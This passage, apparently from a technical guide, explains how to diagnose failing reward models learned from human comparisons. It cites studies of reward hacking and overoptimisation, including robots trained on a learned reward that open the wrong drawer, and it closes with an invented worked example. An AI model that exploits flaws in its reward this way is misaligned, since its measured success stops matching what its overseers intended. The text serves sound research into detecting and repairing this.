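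Later retraining tests had mixed results. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) found that new agents usually did slightly worse than the originals on a walking task. On a four-legged version, when the reward model had also learned how the environment changes, new agents did better than the originals for some numbers of labels. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, used comparisons to correct handwritten rewards for traffic control, pandemic policy and glucose monitoring. New agents performed nearly optimally on all three. Training them for longer helped in the pandemic task but made the glucose agents worse. The researchers suggest training a new agent for only as many steps as the agents trained for during reward learning.

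Rewards learned from demonstrations can also be hard to optimize. In *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, a 2024 paper, an agent learned the desired behavior along with the reward, but a new agent trained on that reward did not learn the behavior.

If the reward is wrong, the usual remedy is to collect comparisons of the behavior that exploits it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare the agent's runs with those of a reference policy. When the handwritten reward ranks the wrong run higher, their loss favors lowering that run's reward over raising the other's. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested ways of continuing training over four rounds of labeling, using a small language model. Refitting the reward model to the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting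 each round from the original policy was also reliable, while policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early exploitation.

### Reward pits from human labels

People can also create traps in the reward when they try to be helpful. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, human judges tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. Instead of encouraging exploration, this created *reward pits*, where the agent kept repeating the same fruitless behavior. Potential shaping avoids this by taking back the bonus when the agent returns, but a judge who sees only two short clips can't track which bonuses to take back.

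In Montezuma's Revenge, judges marked down deaths, which the game's score doesn't penalize, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so it was sometimes worth dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. Judges also made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons. When the researchers added similar mistakes to program-generated labels, performance fell only a little in most games but significantly in Montezuma's Revenge.

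A good test for a reward pit is to add up the learned reward over one cycle of the repeated behavior and compare it with the total for an equally long stretch of real progress. If the cycle's total is higher, judges can compare the two behaviors directly.

### When both returns rise

An agent can learn something wrong even in a run where both returns rise. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, using a frozen reward model that scored camera images. For comparison, they also trained the robot using the simulator's own record of whether it had completed the task, with five runs for each reward. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points with the learned reward and 13.9 with the simulator's. The rate of opening the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points with the learned reward and 1.6 with the simulator's. On a real robot,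 the policies trained on the learned reward opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, compared with 10% for those trained on the simulator's.

The reward model looked accurate because most failures were easy to recognize. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. For wrong-drawer failures alone, it did so 54% of the time, little better than chance, which implies about 91% for the other failures.

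Training under a KL penalty makes an outcome more common if its reward is above the average of the outcomes it can replace, even if success has a higher reward. Before training, 17% of attempts succeeded, 14% opened the wrong drawer and 69% failed in other ways. Suppose their rewards were 0.6, 0.55 and 0.2, with β = 0.2. The best policy's probabilities are the original ones multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled, so successes rise to 46% and wrong-drawer failures to 29%, while other failures fall to 25%.

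Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict, before training, that a block-stacking robot would learn to stack the wrong block in one of three arrangements. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and didn't increase in the other two. An engineer can do the same check by sorting the initial policy's failures into types and calculating the average learned reward of each.

### Controls that isolate the comparisons

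These tests can show that a learned reward is flat, noisy or wrong, but not whether comparisons caused the problem. Finding the cause requires changing one thing at a time.

One control is to train agents on the target reward with the same normalization, exploration bonus, starting policy and number of steps. If they stall too, the reward model isn't the main problem. Published scores are a poor substitute for this control. Ibarz and colleagues report that earlier agents trained on the game score reached 310 in Breakout and 106,000 in Hero, while their own agents reached 85 and 35,000. But they warn that this isn't a like-for-like comparison, since their labels covered less than 1% of the agent's experience. The target reward also isn't always the best reward to train on, because it can have low reward variance or trap the policy at a mediocre output.

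Training a second reward model on scores instead of comparisons, with the same clips and architecture, separates the effect of comparisons from the effect of learning any reward from limited data. If 1,000 comparisons cover 2,000 clips, the second model should get the total reward of each clip. Giving it the reward of every step would also tell it how to divide credit within a clip. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) is a useful template, which uses one network design and averages the predictions of four submodels. The rewards from both models should then be normalized in the same way.

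Both the reward model and the agent need to be trained with several seeds, because a new agent trained on the same reward model repeats that model's errors. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, Kaufmann and colleagues got an average return of 176 with ResponseRank and 44 with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, but the 95% confidence interval for the higher figure was ±194, wide enough to include the lower one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added six seeds to their original three to check that their results weren't due to chance. They then averaged only the middle five of the nine, because returns in several settings had extreme outliers or fell into two groups.

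Three seeds are too few for some statistical tests. Luo and colleagues used a permutation test, which measures how often randomly reassigning the runs to the two rewards would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. With five runs per reward, there are 252 possible assignments, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008, which is the value they found. With three runs per reward, there are only 20 assignments, so the p-value can't go below 2/20, or 0.1.

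Comparing policies at a single point in training can also mislead. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained on one reward model peaked at a rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained on another reward model was rated 542 at that step, although its peak was lower.

### Symptoms and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
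| No reward ever rises | Code or settings | Train on a trivial reward | Fix the code or settings |
| Learned return stays level, rewards nearly equal | Flat reward | Measure reward variance | On-policy pairs; a short period of supervised training first |
| Learned return rises little, similar states get different rewards | Noisy reward | Make changes that shouldn't matter | Ensemble; penalty on sudden changes |
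| Performance drops after each refit | Changing reward | Freeze the reward model | Recompute stored rewards; refit less often |
| Both returns level off, outputs nearly all alike | Stuck at a mediocre output | Score a better policy | Lower the mediocre reward; add demonstrations |
| Learned return rises, target return falls | Wrong optimum | Score a better policy | Compare the bad behavior with good behavior |
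| Original agent succeeds, new agents fail | Too few comparisons of early behavior | Retrain from scratch | Keep early clips; use an ensemble |
| Agent repeats something pointless | Reward pit | Add up the reward for one cycle | Compare the cycle with real progress |
| Success and one kind of failure both rise | That failure scores above average | Average the reward by type of failure | Correct the reward for that failure |

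### An invented run

The numbers in this example are invented. A simulated robot learns to walk in episodes of fixed length. Agents trained on the target reward reach a return of 900. An agent trained on a reward model fitted to 2,000 program-generated comparisons levels off at 400.

The agent quickly learns to stand still when given a trivial reward for doing so, so the code works. On the real task, its return under the learned reward rises from 20 to 60 in the first 300,000 steps and then stays there. An agent trained on the target reward gets a return of 110 under the learned reward. The reward model therefore scores the better agent higher, and the stalled agent has failed to optimize the learned reward.

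The engineer then takes 200 states from the stalled agent's runs. Across different actions in the same state, the learned reward has a variance of 0.0125. Tiny changes in joint position, which don't affect the target reward, produce a variance of 0.01. If the rewards for different actions contain errors with the same variance, only 0.0025 of the 0.0125, or 20%, reflects real differences between actions.

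Averaging five reward models lowers the error variance to 0.004. If their errors were independent, it would have fallen to 0.002, so the models share some errors. Real differences now make up 38% of the variance (0.0025/0.0065).

The engineer freezes the rewards and runs the controls with five seeds each, refitting the reward models for every seed.

| Reward used for training | Final target returns | Average |
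|---|---|---|
| Target, original settings | 880, 890, 900, 910, 920 | 900 |
| Target, same normalization as the learned reward | 840, 850, 860, 870, 880 | 860 |
| Score-fitted, one model | 390, 400, 430, 460, 520 | 440 |
| Comparison-fitted, one model | 360, 380, 390, 420, 450 | 400 |
| Comparison-fitted, average of five models | 700, 740, 760, 790, 810 | 760 |

The comparison-fitted agents fall 500 short of the target. Normalization accounts for 40 of that, and replacing the target with a score-fitted model accounts for another 420. Using comparisons instead of scores accounts for the remaining 40, with a 95% confidence interval from −27 to 107, so it may have made no difference.

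Averaging five reward models recovers 360 of the missing 500. A reward model fitted to exact scores stalled in nearly the same place as the one fitted to comparisons, so the engineer would have been wrong to blame the comparisons. Testing an ensemble of models fitted to exact scores would show whether comparisons explain any of the remaining gap of 100 between the agents and the normalized target.
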